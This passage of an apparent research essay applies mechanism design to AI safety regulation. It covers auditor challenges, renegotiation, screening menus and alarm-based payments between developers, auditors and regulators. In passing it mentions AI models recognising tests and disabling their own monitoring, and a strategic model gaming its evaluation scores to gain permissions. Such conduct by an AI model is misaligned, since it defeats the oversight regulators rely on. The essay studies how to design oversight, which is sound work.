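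The small mechanism is also vulnerable to coordination between the developer and the auditor. Choosing the wrong option costs a dangerous developer only 0.05 on average, while a false report by the auditor would save it 99. If the developer could show the auditor its choice in advance, it would choose to pay on an incident, and the auditor would report S to avoid the fine. The court would have to prevent this.

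### How small doubts undo the sequential mechanism

The seller in the Moore-Repullo mechanism challenges because she knows that the quality is high. Aghion and colleagues ask what happens if she is only almost sure. In their first example, each party receives a signal of the quality that is nearly always right, but the buyer's signal is much more reliable. Suppose that high and low quality are equally likely, and that the buyer's signal is right 99.99 per cent of the time and the seller's 99 per cent.

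Suppose the buyer always reports his signal truthfully. A seller with a high signal is initially 99 per cent sure that the quality is high. If the buyer then announces "low", she concludes that his signal was low and that her own was probably wrong. Her confidence in high quality drops to 0.5 per cent, so she does not challenge. A buyer with a high signal can foresee this, announce "low" and buy an item worth about 14 for 10, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium.

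The seller is supposed to check the buyer's announcement, but she also learns from it, which may or may not be a mistake. Smaller doubts do not help as long as the buyer's signal remains far more reliable than hers. Aghion and colleagues prove that even equilibria in which the parties randomise do not approach truth-telling as the doubts shrink to zero.

Doubts about quality can also create an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low", the seller never challenges, and the buyer would refuse the offer at 6 if the seller did challenge. When the parties know the quality, a threat to refuse a high-quality item at that price is not credible. It can be credible in a second example, where the low signal is usually right when the two signals differ. With the same numbers as before, a buyer with a high signal is 99.5 per cent sure that the quality is high. But an unexpected challenge may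 lead him to think that the seller has a low signal and challenged by mistake. He would then put the chance of high quality at 0.7 per cent, so his best choice would be to refuse. The seller expects him to refuse, so she doesn't challenge.

A dangerous developer could escape the charge of 100 in the same way. It reports S, and the auditor does not challenge the report because it expects the developer to respond by choosing to pay if an incident occurs. That response makes sense if the developer believes that the auditor's tests found the system safe and that the auditor challenged by mistake, and if it trusts those tests more than its own.

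Other sequential mechanisms have the same problem. Suppose a rule is not monotonic because it prescribes different outcomes in θ and θ′ although nobody ranks the outcome for θ any lower in θ′. If a sequential mechanism implements this rule when the parties know the state, its equilibrium in θ is also a Nash equilibrium in θ′, for the same reason that Maskin's condition is necessary. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium in θ′ only because it relies on an empty threat. When the parties are unsure of the state, a party that faces an unexpected move can believe that the state is θ, and the threat becomes credible.

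Aghion and colleagues turn this into a theorem. For any mechanism with finitely many messages that implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium, some arbitrarily small doubts about the state allow a sequential equilibrium with the wrong outcome. Sequential equilibrium extends subgame perfection to parties with private information. The parties' preferences in each state stay the same, so the result does not depend on adding people with unusual preferences. The doubts are small in the strong sense that everyone is nearly certain of the state, nearly certain that everyone else is nearly certain, and so on.

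The theorem shows only that some small doubts do harm. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, objects that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. It also points out that many everyday rules are not monotonic, such as paying higher wages to workers with better outside offers. The point about preferences is a fair objection to the equilibrium in which the buyer defers to the seller's signal about the item's value to the buyer. It does less to restore honesty, because the buyer in the first example already had the better signal. It also fits safety states rather poorly, because a developer's expected cost from a payment on an incident depends on how likely the incident is, and an auditor with better tests may know more about that.

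Monotonic rules are much less fragile. If a finite mechanism fully implements such a rule and each party would strictly lose by deviating from the right equilibrium, that equilibrium survives small doubts and no very different ones appear. The earlier game in which the developer and the auditor could each take a test contract has these properties. The two parties also report at the same time, so hearing the developer report S cannot dissuade the auditor from reporting D. The small virtual mechanism is robust for the same reasons, since the rule it implements exactly is monotonic. Robustness to doubt therefore depends a good deal on whether the court can pay an auditor after an incident as well as charge a developer.

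### Laboratory evidence

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, had buyers and sellers play a Moore-Repullo mechanism in a laboratory, both with perfect information about the item's value and with slight uncertainty. Even with perfect information, the mechanism failed to produce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases. Many of the lies came from buyers who doubted that their partners would act rationally, and many buyers believed that lying would earn them more. Under slight uncertainty, lies were significantly more frequent and more persistent.

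The payoffs in Hart and Moore's example show why such beliefs matter. A buyer with a high-quality item gains 4 if he lies and the seller accepts, and loses 1 if she challenges. He does better by lying if he thinks the chance of a challenge is below 80 per cent. The seller gets 10 if she lets the lie pass, 15 if she challenges and the buyer takes the offer, and −2 if she challenges and he refuses it. She should challenge only if she is at least 71 per cent sure that he will take the offer, so a buyer could reasonably think that she might not.

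The buyer may also retaliate. Refusing the offer lowers his average payoff by only 1, from 8 to 7, but lowers the seller's by 17. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2024) cites Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) on this motive, called negative reciprocity, in which people are worse off when their opponent does well. A buyer who has just lost 9 because of the seller might well give up 1 more to punish her. If she expects this, she will not challenge him, so he can lie safely.

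Larger fines discourage lying, but they also make it riskier to tell the truth. With a fine of 100 instead of 9, the buyer would lie only if he thought the chance of a challenge was below about 4 per cent. But an honest buyer of a low-quality item would lose 95 if the seller challenged him by mistake. If he thought this was more than about 4 per cent likely, he would rather announce "high" and overpay by 4.

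Some sequential mechanisms do better in experiments. Echenique and Núñez point to experiments on "shortlisting", in which one party proposes a list of options and the other picks one. Subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts behaviour well in these experiments. Shortlisting has only two steps, so the first party has less to work out, and it has no fines, so the second party has less to resent.

Chen, Holden, Kunimoto, Sun and Wilkening (2023) instead keep the stages but have the parties report simultaneously, which removes the announcement that misleads the seller. Echenique and Núñez describe these two-stage mechanisms as using lotteries and achieving full implementation under complete information. The mechanisms also rest on a weaker assumption about behaviour, initial rationalizability. Roughly, the parties begin by expecting each other to act rationally but may believe anything after a surprise,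 so the mechanisms do not depend on how a party interprets an unexpected challenge.

### Price and Choose

Echenique and Núñez's own proposal uses no fines or lotteries. Two parties who know each other's preferences must choose one of several options. The first party sets a price for each option. Prices can be positive or negative but must add up to zero. The second party then picks an option and pays the first party that option's price.

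The first party does best by making the second indifferent between all the options. If one option were worse for the second party than the others, the first could lower that option's price and raise the other prices slightly, earning more without changing the choice. The second party therefore always gets the average value it places on the options. The first party gets the rest of the total value, so it wants the option with the greatest total value. In equilibrium the second party chooses that option, since otherwise the first could make it slightly cheaper.

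Suppose a developer and a group of hospitals both know whether a medical AI system is safe, and have to decide whether to launch it or delay. A launch is worth 60 to the developer in either state. To the hospitals it is worth 20 if the system is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. A delay is worth 0 to everyone. The hospitals charge the developer 30 for launching and pay it 30 for delaying, which leaves the developer with 30 either way. The developer then launches if the system is safe and delays if it is dangerous.

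The decision is right in both states, but the developer pays when its system is safe and receives money when it is dangerous, which is the opposite of what the regulator wants. The mechanism can implement efficient decisions, but the payments depend on how much the parties value the options rather than on a rule the regulator has chosen.

A price cap can protect the second party. Echenique and Núñez show that the mechanism still leads to efficient decisions if prices are capped and no longer have to add up to zero. With a cap of 10, the hospitals would charge 10 for a launch and offer 50 for a delay. The decisions would stay the same, but the developer would keep 50 in both states. The cap therefore limits what a developer with few assets might owe, at the hospitals' expense.

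The mechanism also still works under some departures from perfect rationality. Echenique and Núñez assume that each party may settle for slightly less than the best it could get, and that the second party uses this leeway to hurt the first as much as possible. The efficient option is still the only equilibrium outcome when it is unique and the leeway is small enough. The assumption of hostility is relevant because experiments on dividing shared property suggest that second movers do tend to be hostile.

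Echenique and Núñez show by example that the rule their mechanism implements is not Maskin monotonic, because the price of the chosen option can change when the second party comes to dislike an option that nobody chooses. But the theorem on small doubts about the state does not strictly apply, since the first party can name any of a continuum of prices. Echenique and Núñez leave open whether their mechanism is fragile to such doubts, and they name the assumption of complete information as a main shortcoming.

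### Limiting the damage from mistakes

The developer's version of the Moore-Repullo mechanism imposes large penalties when someone makes a mistake. If the auditor wrongly challenges a safe developer, the developer pays 150 and may owe another 50 if an incident occurs. Gavan and Penta's safe implementation addresses this problem by also requiring acceptable outcomes after a departure from equilibrium. The designer specifies which outcomes are acceptable in each state and how many parties may deviate before the guarantee no longer holds.

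The court does not know the state, so it does not know which punishments are acceptable, and the mechanism must elicit this as well. In addition to their stricter version of Maskin's condition, Gavan and Penta therefore require the set of acceptable outcomes itself to vary monotonically with preferences. If the possible preferences are varied enough, even safety requirements that look modest are impossible to meet under any theory of behaviour.

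These conditions are easier to meet when payments can vary continuously and preferences shift steadily in one direction as the state changes. In a 2023 version of their paper, Gavan and Penta show that any single-valued rule can then be implemented with outcomes as close to the right one as the designer likes, as long as fewer than half the parties deviate. Claims that pay out after an incident seem to fit, because they are worth more relative to money now if the system is dangerous.

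With only a developer and an auditor, "fewer than half" of the parties means none, so the result offers no protection against mistakes. If an insurer also knows the state, one of the three can make a mistake and the developer will still pay almost the right amount. The court can then use much smaller test contracts. For example, the auditor could pay 0.5 now and receive 5 on an incident, which is worth −0.45 to it in S and 0.5 in D, so the contract still exposes a false claim of S. But the smaller contract also makes the auditor cheaper to bribe, since any payment above 0.5 would be enough to keep it silent.

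Safe implementation limits what a mistake costs but does not make mistakes rarer, and it cannot rescue a payment rule that fails Maskin monotonicity.

### What common knowledge would demand of a developer and its auditor

The state is common knowledge if the developer and the auditor both know whether the system is dangerous, each knows that the other knows, and so on indefinitely. The theorem on small doubts concerns parties who are very close to common knowledge, but a developer that puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent is far from it.

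Such a developer would defeat the sequential mechanism without lying. It puts the probability of an incident at 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 per cent, so paying 50 if one occurs would cost it 3.35 on average, less than paying 5 now. It would answer a challenge by choosing the later payment, and the auditor would lose 10 even if the system was dangerous. A challenge succeeds only if the developer thinks the chance of danger is above 47 per cent.

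The auditor would also find it hard to ignore the developer's report. Suppose the auditor's own tests lead it to put the chance of danger at 60 per cent. It knows that the developer has run many more tests, and believes that these correctly classify 95 per cent of safe systems and 95 per cent of dangerous ones. If it believes a report of "safe", its estimate falls to about 7 per cent. A suspicious auditor would discount the report, but could not be sure by how much. The regulator can avoid this problem by collecting the auditor's report before the developer announces anything.

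Sharing evidence would bring the developer's and auditor's information closer together. An auditor could work inside the lab, see every test result when the developer does, and discuss the results with the engineers. The results might then be common knowledge, but the safety state would not be if the developer and auditor disagreed about what the results meant, or if the model behaved differently outside the tests. Each would also need to be confident that the other had no further evidence, which is difficult when the developer controls the computers that run the tests.

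A demonstration that convinced both parties, such as a model repeatedly disabling its own monitoring in front of witnesses, could make danger common knowledge. But a court could probably understand such a demonstration too, and would then hardly need a mechanism that relies on what the parties know. The sequential mechanism is most useful when the evidence is conclusive to two experts but impossible to convey to a judge. That may happen with the quality of a building or a piece of software, but it is harder to imagine for the safety of an advanced AI system, about which even experts are often unsure.

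## Whether an unverifiable state is non-contractible

A court that cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one cannot enforce the clause "pay 100 if the system is dangerous". But a contract can still make the payment depend on the state indirectly, through the choices of people who know it, as the Moore-Repullo mechanism does. Strictly speaking, a state is non-contractible only if no enforceable contract can make the outcome depend on it, directly or through what the parties report and choose. Economists often use the term more loosely, for any state a court cannot verify, and assume that the parties must do without the clause.

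### Proof, description and commitment

A contract might be unable to condition payments on a state for three reasons. The parties may be unable to prove the state to a court, to describe it when they sign, or to commit themselves to the contract they have written. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) also mentions the cost of writing everything down, but sets it aside because economists have no accepted way to measure it.

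AI safety raises all three problems. Proof is the most obvious, but describing the state is also hard. "Liable to cause serious harm" is clear enough as a general idea, but a contract signed today may cover a model the developer trains in two years, and nobody can list the ways that model might fail. OpenAI's own tests of one of its models missed failures that emerged only when staff used it.

How firmly a rule commits the parties depends on who made it. A developer and its insurer can cancel a private contract if both agree. They cannot repeal a statute, but a regulator may still settle for less than the law prescribes, especially if hospitals or banks rely on the developer's AI system.

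### Control rights in incomplete contracts

Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, start from the problem that parties may be unable to describe the possible states well enough for a court to verify later which one occurred. The contract then has gaps, and somebody has to decide what happens in them. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this authority a residual control right and argued that owning an asset means having this right over it.

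*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has too many possible impurities to list in a contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract allows the mine to deliver high-ash coal. The mine can charge a great deal for switching to cleaner coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. Economists call this hold-up. A plant owner who foresees it may build elsewhere, even if that wastes money on transport.

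Buying the mine solves the problem, since the plant's owner can then order the cleaner coal. But the mine's manager now needs the owner's permission to try a new idea and may have to give up part of the gain, so she has less reason to look for new ideas. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose efforts outside the contract matter more.

Hart and two colleagues applied the same reasoning to private prisons. The contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but leave gaps on the use of force and the quality of staff, so a contractor can save money by hiring unqualified guards. An AI developer could likewise meet every term of a safety contract while cutting the staff who would notice a problem the contract does not mention.

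### The irrelevance theorem

The hold-up argument assumes that the power plant's owner cannot describe future events but can predict how much they will cost. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that people who can foresee their payoffs this well can write those payoffs into the contract and fill in the physical details later.

Suppose a buyer will need one particular good, worth v to her, but nobody yet knows which. The contract can let the seller describe a good later and the buyer accept it and pay v, or reject it and pay nothing. Any other good is worth nothing to her, so the seller does best to offer the right one. In the general version, one party later announces which actions are possible and what each is worth to both parties, and the other can challenge the announcement in a sequential mechanism.

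Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem gives conditions under which the parties can obtain the same payoffs this way as if they had been able to describe every state in advance. As Maskin stresses, they may still do worse than they would with a court that could see the state. The theorem does not solve the problem of proving to a court which state occurred.

The main condition concerns states that look the same to the parties. Let u_i(x, y, θ) be what party i gets from action x and a sum of money y in state θ. Two states θ and θ′ are equivalent if there is a one-to-one matching π between their actions, along with numbers α_i > 0 and β_i, such that

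u_i(x, y, θ) = α_i u_i(π(x), y, θ′) + β_i

for both parties and for all actions and sums of money. Each party then ranks its options, and lotteries over them, in the same way in both states. A contract is welfare-neutral if it gives the parties matching utilities in equivalent states, and the theorem covers only contracts of this kind.

If the court can order only money, the regulator's payment rule is not welfare-neutral. S and D are then equivalent, so a welfare-neutral contract has to charge the same amount in both. This is the limit on money-only payments described earlier. Claims that pay out after an incident avoid this limit, because S and D are no longer equivalent once the contract can include such claims.

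Maskin and Tirole show that welfare neutrality does not make the parties worse off if two further conditions hold: the parties' relative valuation of money is the same in equivalent states, and such states provide no information about anyone's earlier effort. Safety fails the second condition because a careful developer is more likely to build a safe system.

Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker whose widget comes out blue if he works and red if he shirks, though nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentions colours can pay him for blue widgets. But if nobody thought of colours when they signed, no later game can reveal the colour, because it affects nobody's preferences. The same applies to signs of carelessness in AI development. To penalise a developer for ignoring evidence that its model recognises tests, the parties have to think of that evidence before they sign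 the contract.

The theorem's other premises fit AI safety unevenly:

- **Foreseen payoffs.** The parties must agree on how likely each payoff is. Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect of real people, and it is harder still for losses that have never occurred.
- **Shared knowledge of the state.** Both parties learn the state before they play the mechanism. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that indescribability would add no further cost if they did not, but the cost of the hidden information would remain, and a developer usually knows more than its auditor.
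- **Verifiable actions.** The court must be able to tell whether an action is possible. It can do this for a release or a pause, but hardly for "repair the model so that it is safe".
- **No renegotiation.** The parties must carry out the contract even when both would rather change it.

### Threats that the parties renegotiate away

Suppose an investor funds a developer on condition that the developer pays the investor 100 if the system is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. Both will know the state, and each will report whether the system is dangerous or safe. If their reports differ, the contract keeps the system off the market for a year, which costs each party 150 in either state. Each cell below gives the developer's payoff and then the investor's. The last column assumes they can renegotiate and have equal bargaining power.

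| Reports | Under the contract | After renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Both report S | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Both report D | −100, 100 | −100, 100 |
| The reports differ | −150, −150 | 0, 0 |

If the developer and the investor stick to the contract, telling the truth is an equilibrium in both states. But once their reports differ, both would rather release the system than lose 300 between them, so they agree to release it and share the gain. A developer with a dangerous system can therefore report S and avoid the 100, which means telling the truth is no longer an equilibrium in D. The public, which may suffer if the system is released, is not a party to this agreement.

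Dividing the gain differently does not help. Let t be the net payment from the developer to the investor when the developer reports S and the investor reports D. The developer tells the truth in D only if t is at least 100, and the investor tells the truth in S only if t is at most 0, so no value of t works. More elaborate games have the same contradiction, because the developer can always behave as it would with a safe system while the investor behaves as it would with a dangerous one.

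The contradiction disappears if t is itself a claim on an incident, worth 0 in S and 100 in D. If the probability of an incident is 1 per cent in S and 20 per cent in D, the developer would have to owe about 526 after an incident, the same sum needed to make bribing the auditor unprofitable. But if the developer could pay that much, the parties would not need the reports. The investor could pay about 5.3 now and receive 526 after an incident, for an expected gain of 0 in S and 100 in D. For parties who care only about expected money and can always renegotiate, the reports therefore cannot overcome the limit on what the developer can pay.

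Moore and Hart had already concluded in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that the parties' freedom to rescind a contract severely limits the revisions it can provide for. Maskin and Moore (1999) worked out which rules the parties can still implement in *Implementation and Renegotiation*. One approach is to replace each outcome with the one the parties would renegotiate it to in each state, and then ask what a mechanism can achieve with these new outcomes.

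Sometimes a mechanism leaves the parties no better off than they would be with no contract. This happens in Ilya Segal's model and in the one in Hart and Moore (1999), *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, because there are so many possible states. Maskin and Tirole cite Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch for a similar result. In Che and Hausch's model, one party's investment can benefit the other, as a developer's spending on safety benefits its investors and customers.

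Maskin and Tirole doubt that rational parties must accept renegotiation. The parties could register their contract publicly and have an arbitrator run the mechanism. They could also agree that whoever produces evidence of a second contract collects a large penalty from the other, which would give each a reason to reveal any secret deal. The penalty would work better against written contracts than against informal understandings, which leave little evidence.

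Maskin and Tirole also have a solution that works even with renegotiation if the parties dislike risk. When a challenge fails, the court tosses a coin instead of imposing a fine, and the challenger either pays the other party a sum g or receives g from it. The other party gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. A challenger who dislikes risk, however, will avoid making a false challenge. The parties might cancel the gamble before a false challenge fails, but the challenger would have to give up something in return, and a large enough g keeps that loss large.

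The required size of g depends on the challenger's wealth. For an investor with 1,000 million dollars and logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion, g must be 436 million to hurt as much as a certain loss of 100 million. For an investor with 10,000 million, it must be about 1,411 million. Large insurers and funds are the parties most likely to back an AI developer, and they would need the largest gambles.

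### Fines paid to an outsider

Keeping the system off the market destroyed value that the developer and the investor could save by renegotiating, whereas a fine only moves money. Baliga and Sjöström therefore argue that renegotiation is less of a problem if the fines go to a third party, who need not know the state. In the example, the developer and the investor would each pay 150 to a public fund when their reports differ. They would like to cancel the fines, but the fund would refuse because it would lose 300. Truthful reporting is again an equilibrium in both states, but so is agreeing on a false report.

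This requires the fund to have a right to the money. In Maskin's version of the problem, the fund has no such right, so the two parties rewrite the contract just before the fine is due and split the money between them.

A fund that does have the right may collude with the developer. Suppose it secretly promises to return the developer's 150 and add 50 from the investor's fine. A developer with a dangerous system then reports S. If the investor truthfully reports D, the developer gains 50 instead of losing 100, the fund keeps 100 and the investor loses 150. An investor who suspects such a deal will also report S, and the developer pays nothing.

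Hart doubts that the colluding parties could enforce their agreement, since the original contract can make that agreement illicit. This offers some protection, but companies that deal with each other year after year can often keep a bargain without a court. The state treasury would therefore be a safer recipient than a fund run by the AI industry.

Hart admits that defending the theory of incomplete contracts against Maskin and Tirole takes strong assumptions, and he is not comfortable with them. The parties must be risk-neutral, must be unable to use a third party, and must always be able to renegotiate after the mechanism has finished. Yet eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their mechanism, he knew of no real contract that used one like it, and he concluded that people are not fully rational. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, had noted the tension between assuming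 that parties are rational and assuming that they find contingencies too costly to write down. A regulator who tried such a mechanism for AI safety would have no experience to draw on, though the lack of real examples does not show that it would fail.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) brought this literature to AI, but they considered a different contract. They compare the reward function, which scores an AI system's behaviour in training, to an employment contract. Like people who draft contracts, designers cannot foresee every circumstance. Some goals also cannot be taught with known training methods, which is the counterpart of non-contractibility. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* concludes that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

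Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function does not mention vases. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it, because law and custom fill the gap. They think that AI systems will need some way to draw on such outside norms.

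Another of their lessons is that if an agent has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for instance, encourages them to teach to the test. A charge that depends on one safety test would likewise draw the developer's effort toward that test and away from dangers that nobody measures.

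In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield said their ideas about AI systems that overtly resist changes to their rewards were speculative. Models have since been found to increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which strengthens the comparison with a strategic worker, though recognising a test is far from resisting correction. This ability also makes the regulator's task harder. The developer cannot fully specify what the system should do, so the regulator can hardly specify in advance every failure for which the developer should pay.

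### What a right to halt can do

Even where the parties cannot make a payment depend on the state, they can choose who has the power to stop a launch. In the earlier example of a medical AI system, a launch is worth 60 to the developer in either state. It is worth 20 to the hospitals if the system is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. Suppose both sides know the state and the hospitals have the right to halt the launch. The hospitals will allow a safe launch and block a dangerous one. The developer cannot buy their consent to a dangerous launch, because they would want at least 100 and the launch is worth only 60 to the developer. The decision therefore depends on the state, even though the court enforces only the hospitals' right to refuse.

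If the developer has the right to decide whether to launch, the hospitals have to pay it not to launch a dangerous system. With equal bargaining power, they pay 80, halfway between the 60 the developer gives up and the 100 the hospitals save. The developer's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Safe system | Dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer decides** | 60 | 80 |
| **Hospitals can halt** | 40 | 0 |

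A developer that controls the launch earns more from a dangerous system than from a safe one. Giving the hospitals the right to halt reverses this, but it also lets them charge 20 for consenting to a safe launch. Precautions that cost 20 and raise the chance of a safe system from 60 to 90 per cent are worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 to the two sides together. They are worth only 0.3 × 40 = 12 to the developer, so it does not take them, which is the hold-up problem again. One remedy, discussed by Hart, is to write bargaining power into the contract. If the developer could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would keep the whole 80 from a safe launch and take the precautions.

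The right must also go to someone who bears the harm. If the hospitals suffered only 30 of the 100 and the public suffered the rest, the developer could buy the hospitals' consent to a dangerous launch for 45, and both would gain. A regulator that is not allowed to sell its consent would be a better holder of the right.

Control can also change hands when something verifiable happens. Hart describes work by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which investors should take over from a manager in bad states. He also describes a study of venture capital contracts, which often work this way, for example by giving the investor control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. A regulator could similarly gain the right to halt a system after a failed test or a reported accident. The right would then depend on the test or the accident rather than on the safety state.

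Whoever holds the right also needs to know when to use it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's preferred choice in practice. Hospitals that do not know the state would allow the launch if they put the chance of danger below one in six. If they put it at 10 per cent, they would allow the launch even if the developer's private tests suggested 30 per cent, though they would have halted it had they known the results.

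## When only the developer knows how safe its system is

A developer that wants to launch will tell the hospitals its system is safe, whatever its private tests showed. The mechanisms so far have mostly relied on a second informed party, such as an auditor, to contradict a false report. If only the developer knows the state, the rules have to make honest reporting in its interest without that check. Economists call this problem screening.

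### Reports and menus

Suppose a regulator sets up an elaborate procedure with questionnaires, interviews and appeals, and a developer does best by sending the messages m_S if its system is safe and m_D if it is dangerous. The regulator could instead ask only whether the system is safe (S) or dangerous (D), and have the court enter the corresponding messages into the old procedure on the developer's behalf. A developer with a dangerous system would have done no better by sending m_S in the old procedure, so it has no reason to report S now.

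By the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a mechanism in which the developer only reports the state and does so truthfully in equilibrium. A payment rule therefore cannot be implemented if no mechanism of this second kind both produces the rule's payments and makes honest reporting optimal for the developer.

The regulator can publish a menu of contracts and let the developer choose one, instead of asking it to report how safe its system is. The result is the same because each report leads to a contract, so a developer that reports its state is in effect choosing a contract.

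Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply the principle to cases where the AI system itself is the informed party. They point out that company policies which tie a model's permissions to its evaluation results are menus, because a strategic model could choose its permissions by controlling its scores. Their version of the principle also covers what the system does after it reports, so the rules have to deter it from misreporting, from disobeying its instructions, and from doing both.

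Uniqueness is a smaller problem with one informed party than with two. The developer and the auditor could agree on a false report because each one's best message depended on the other's. A developer choosing alone from a menu takes the contract it likes best, so a wrong outcome can arise only from a tie. The regulator can break the tie by making the intended contract slightly cheaper for the developer.

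### What can separate the two types

In economics, a party's types are the possible states of its private information. If the menu contains only sums of money, both types of developer choose to pay the smallest. Given a choice between paying 0 and paying 100, the developer pays 0 in both S and D. This is worse than the earlier result on payments in money alone, because no truthful equilibrium exists. The earlier result ruled out full implementation but left a truthful equilibrium alongside the false one.

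A menu can separate the types if it also includes something they value differently. Suppose a broad release is worth 100 to the developer of a safe system and a restricted release is worth 40. A dangerous developer expects failures and complaints, so it values the two releases at 60 and 30. Broad release is worth an extra 60 to the safe developer but only an extra 30 to the dangerous one. If the regulator charges 45 more for a broad release, the safe developer buys it and the dangerous one chooses the restricted release.

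The example satisfies single crossing, which means that one type is willing to pay more than the other for each step to a broader release. When single crossing holds and types differ in one dimension, prices can support any assignment in which higher types never get less. *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) notes that most applications do not have this property. Rochet's earlier paper, *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987), gives a more general condition, cyclical monotonicity.

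Let b_i(y) be the most that type i would pay for y, and let y_i be what the regulator intends for type i. A type that takes what is intended for type j gains b_i(y_j) − b_i(y_i) before prices. Cyclical monotonicity requires that, for every cycle of types i_1, i_2, …, i_n with i_{n+1} = i_1,

Σ_k [b_{i_k}(y_{i_{k+1}}) − b_{i_k}(y_{i_k})] ≤ 0.

The condition is necessary because type i chooses y_i over y_j only if y_j costs more by at least what type i would gain from switching. When these inequalities are added around a cycle, the prices cancel and the formula remains. Rochet proved that the condition is also sufficient if utility is linear in money.

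With two types, the only cycle to check is from S to D and back. In the release example, the gains from switching add up to (40 − 100) + (60 − 30) = −30, so suitable prices exist. With three types, checking pairs may not be enough. Suppose one system is dangerous because it helps with cyberattacks, another because it helps with biological weapons, and a third because it evades oversight, and each has its own restrictions. If each developer would gain 10 by taking the next one's restrictions and lose 15 by taking the previous one's, every pair adds up to −5, but the full cycle adds up to 30. To keep developers from switching, each set of restrictions would have to cost at least 10 more than the one before it, all the way around the cycle, which is impossible.

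*(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) extends both conditions to parties whose utility is not linear in money, which matters when a payment is large enough to change how the payer feels about risk. The extension assumes that money can always compensate for a change in the outcome, which is not true for a developer that has already paid all it has.

Under the release menu, the safe developer pays between 30 and 60 more than the dangerous one, but the payment rule requires it to pay 100 less. To reverse this, the regulator has to pair the lower payment with a requirement that costs a dangerous developer more than a safe one. Suppose that giving inspectors full access for a year costs a safe developer 10 in staff time and a dangerous one 110, mostly in forced repairs. If developers can choose between granting access and paying 100, the dangerous one pays and the safe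 one grants access, though it still loses 10.

Burdens and permissions do not always sort developers or models usefully. Bergemann and colleagues consider a designer who knows neither how capable an AI system is nor how far its aims differ from the designer's. If more capable systems are better aligned, the designer can do as well with a menu of permissions as with full knowledge of both. If more capable systems are worse aligned, the designer can do no better than to give every system the same permissions.

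### Payments that depend on an alarm

If a public signal is more likely in one state than in the other, payments that depend on the signal can serve as the burden. *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988) studies a buyer who does not know a seller's costs but later sees a signal related to them. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) studies a seller who uses what bidders know about each other. Under suitable conditions, the uninformed side in both models does as well as if it had known the other side's private information.

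Suppose an independent monitor watches the AI system for six months, and its alarm sounds with probability 10 per cent if the system is safe and 60 per cent if it is dangerous. The court can see whether the alarm has sounded. Before monitoring starts, the developer reports that the system is safe (S) or dangerous (D). If it reports D, it pays 100, and if it reports S, it receives 20 if there is no alarm and pays 180 if there is one. The table shows what the developer pays, so a negative number is money it receives.

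| Contract | No alarm | Alarm | Average in S | Average in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Report D** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Report S** | −20 | 180 | 0 | 100 |
| **Report S, steeper version** | −22 | 198 | 0 | 110 |

A safe developer that reports S pays 0.1 × 180 − 0.9 × 20 = 0 on average. A dangerous developer that reports S pays 0.6 × 180 − 0.4 × 20 = 100 on average. Honesty would also cost it 100, so it is indifferent. Under the steeper schedule, lying costs a dangerous developer 110 on average, so it prefers honesty, and a safe developer still pays nothing on average.

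*On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) restates Riordan and Sappington's formula for the reward and penalty. Let G be the gain from lying, p the probability that an honest developer gets the good signal, and p′ the probability that a liar gets it. The reward is G(1 − p)/(p − p′) and the penalty is Gp/(p − p′). With G = 100, p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.4, the reward is 20 and the penalty is 180.

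Rahman (2011), in *Detecting Profitable Deviations*, explains why such schemes work. A lie is detectable if it changes how often each signal follows each report. If dangerous developers report S, alarms follow that report more than 10 per cent of the time. The regulator can then pay the developer when there is no alarm, charge it when there is one, and widen the gap until lying costs more than it gains. With finitely many types, an outcome is implementable exactly when every profitable lie is detectable.

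In this example the regulator hardly needs the report, because if every developer had to take the contract meant for S, developers would still pay an average of 0 in S and 100 in D. The menu adds the option of paying a fixed 100. When a developer chooses it, the regulator learns that the system is dangerous before any alarm.

The payments average to zero for safe developers, but one in ten pays 180 and the others each receive 20. The scheme therefore fails if the regulator requires that a safe developer never lose money. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (2026) reports that Crémer and McLean's result needs participants to accept the contract before the signal arrives, and that full extraction is generally impossible if they must also be willing to accept it afterwards.

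### What the court can collect

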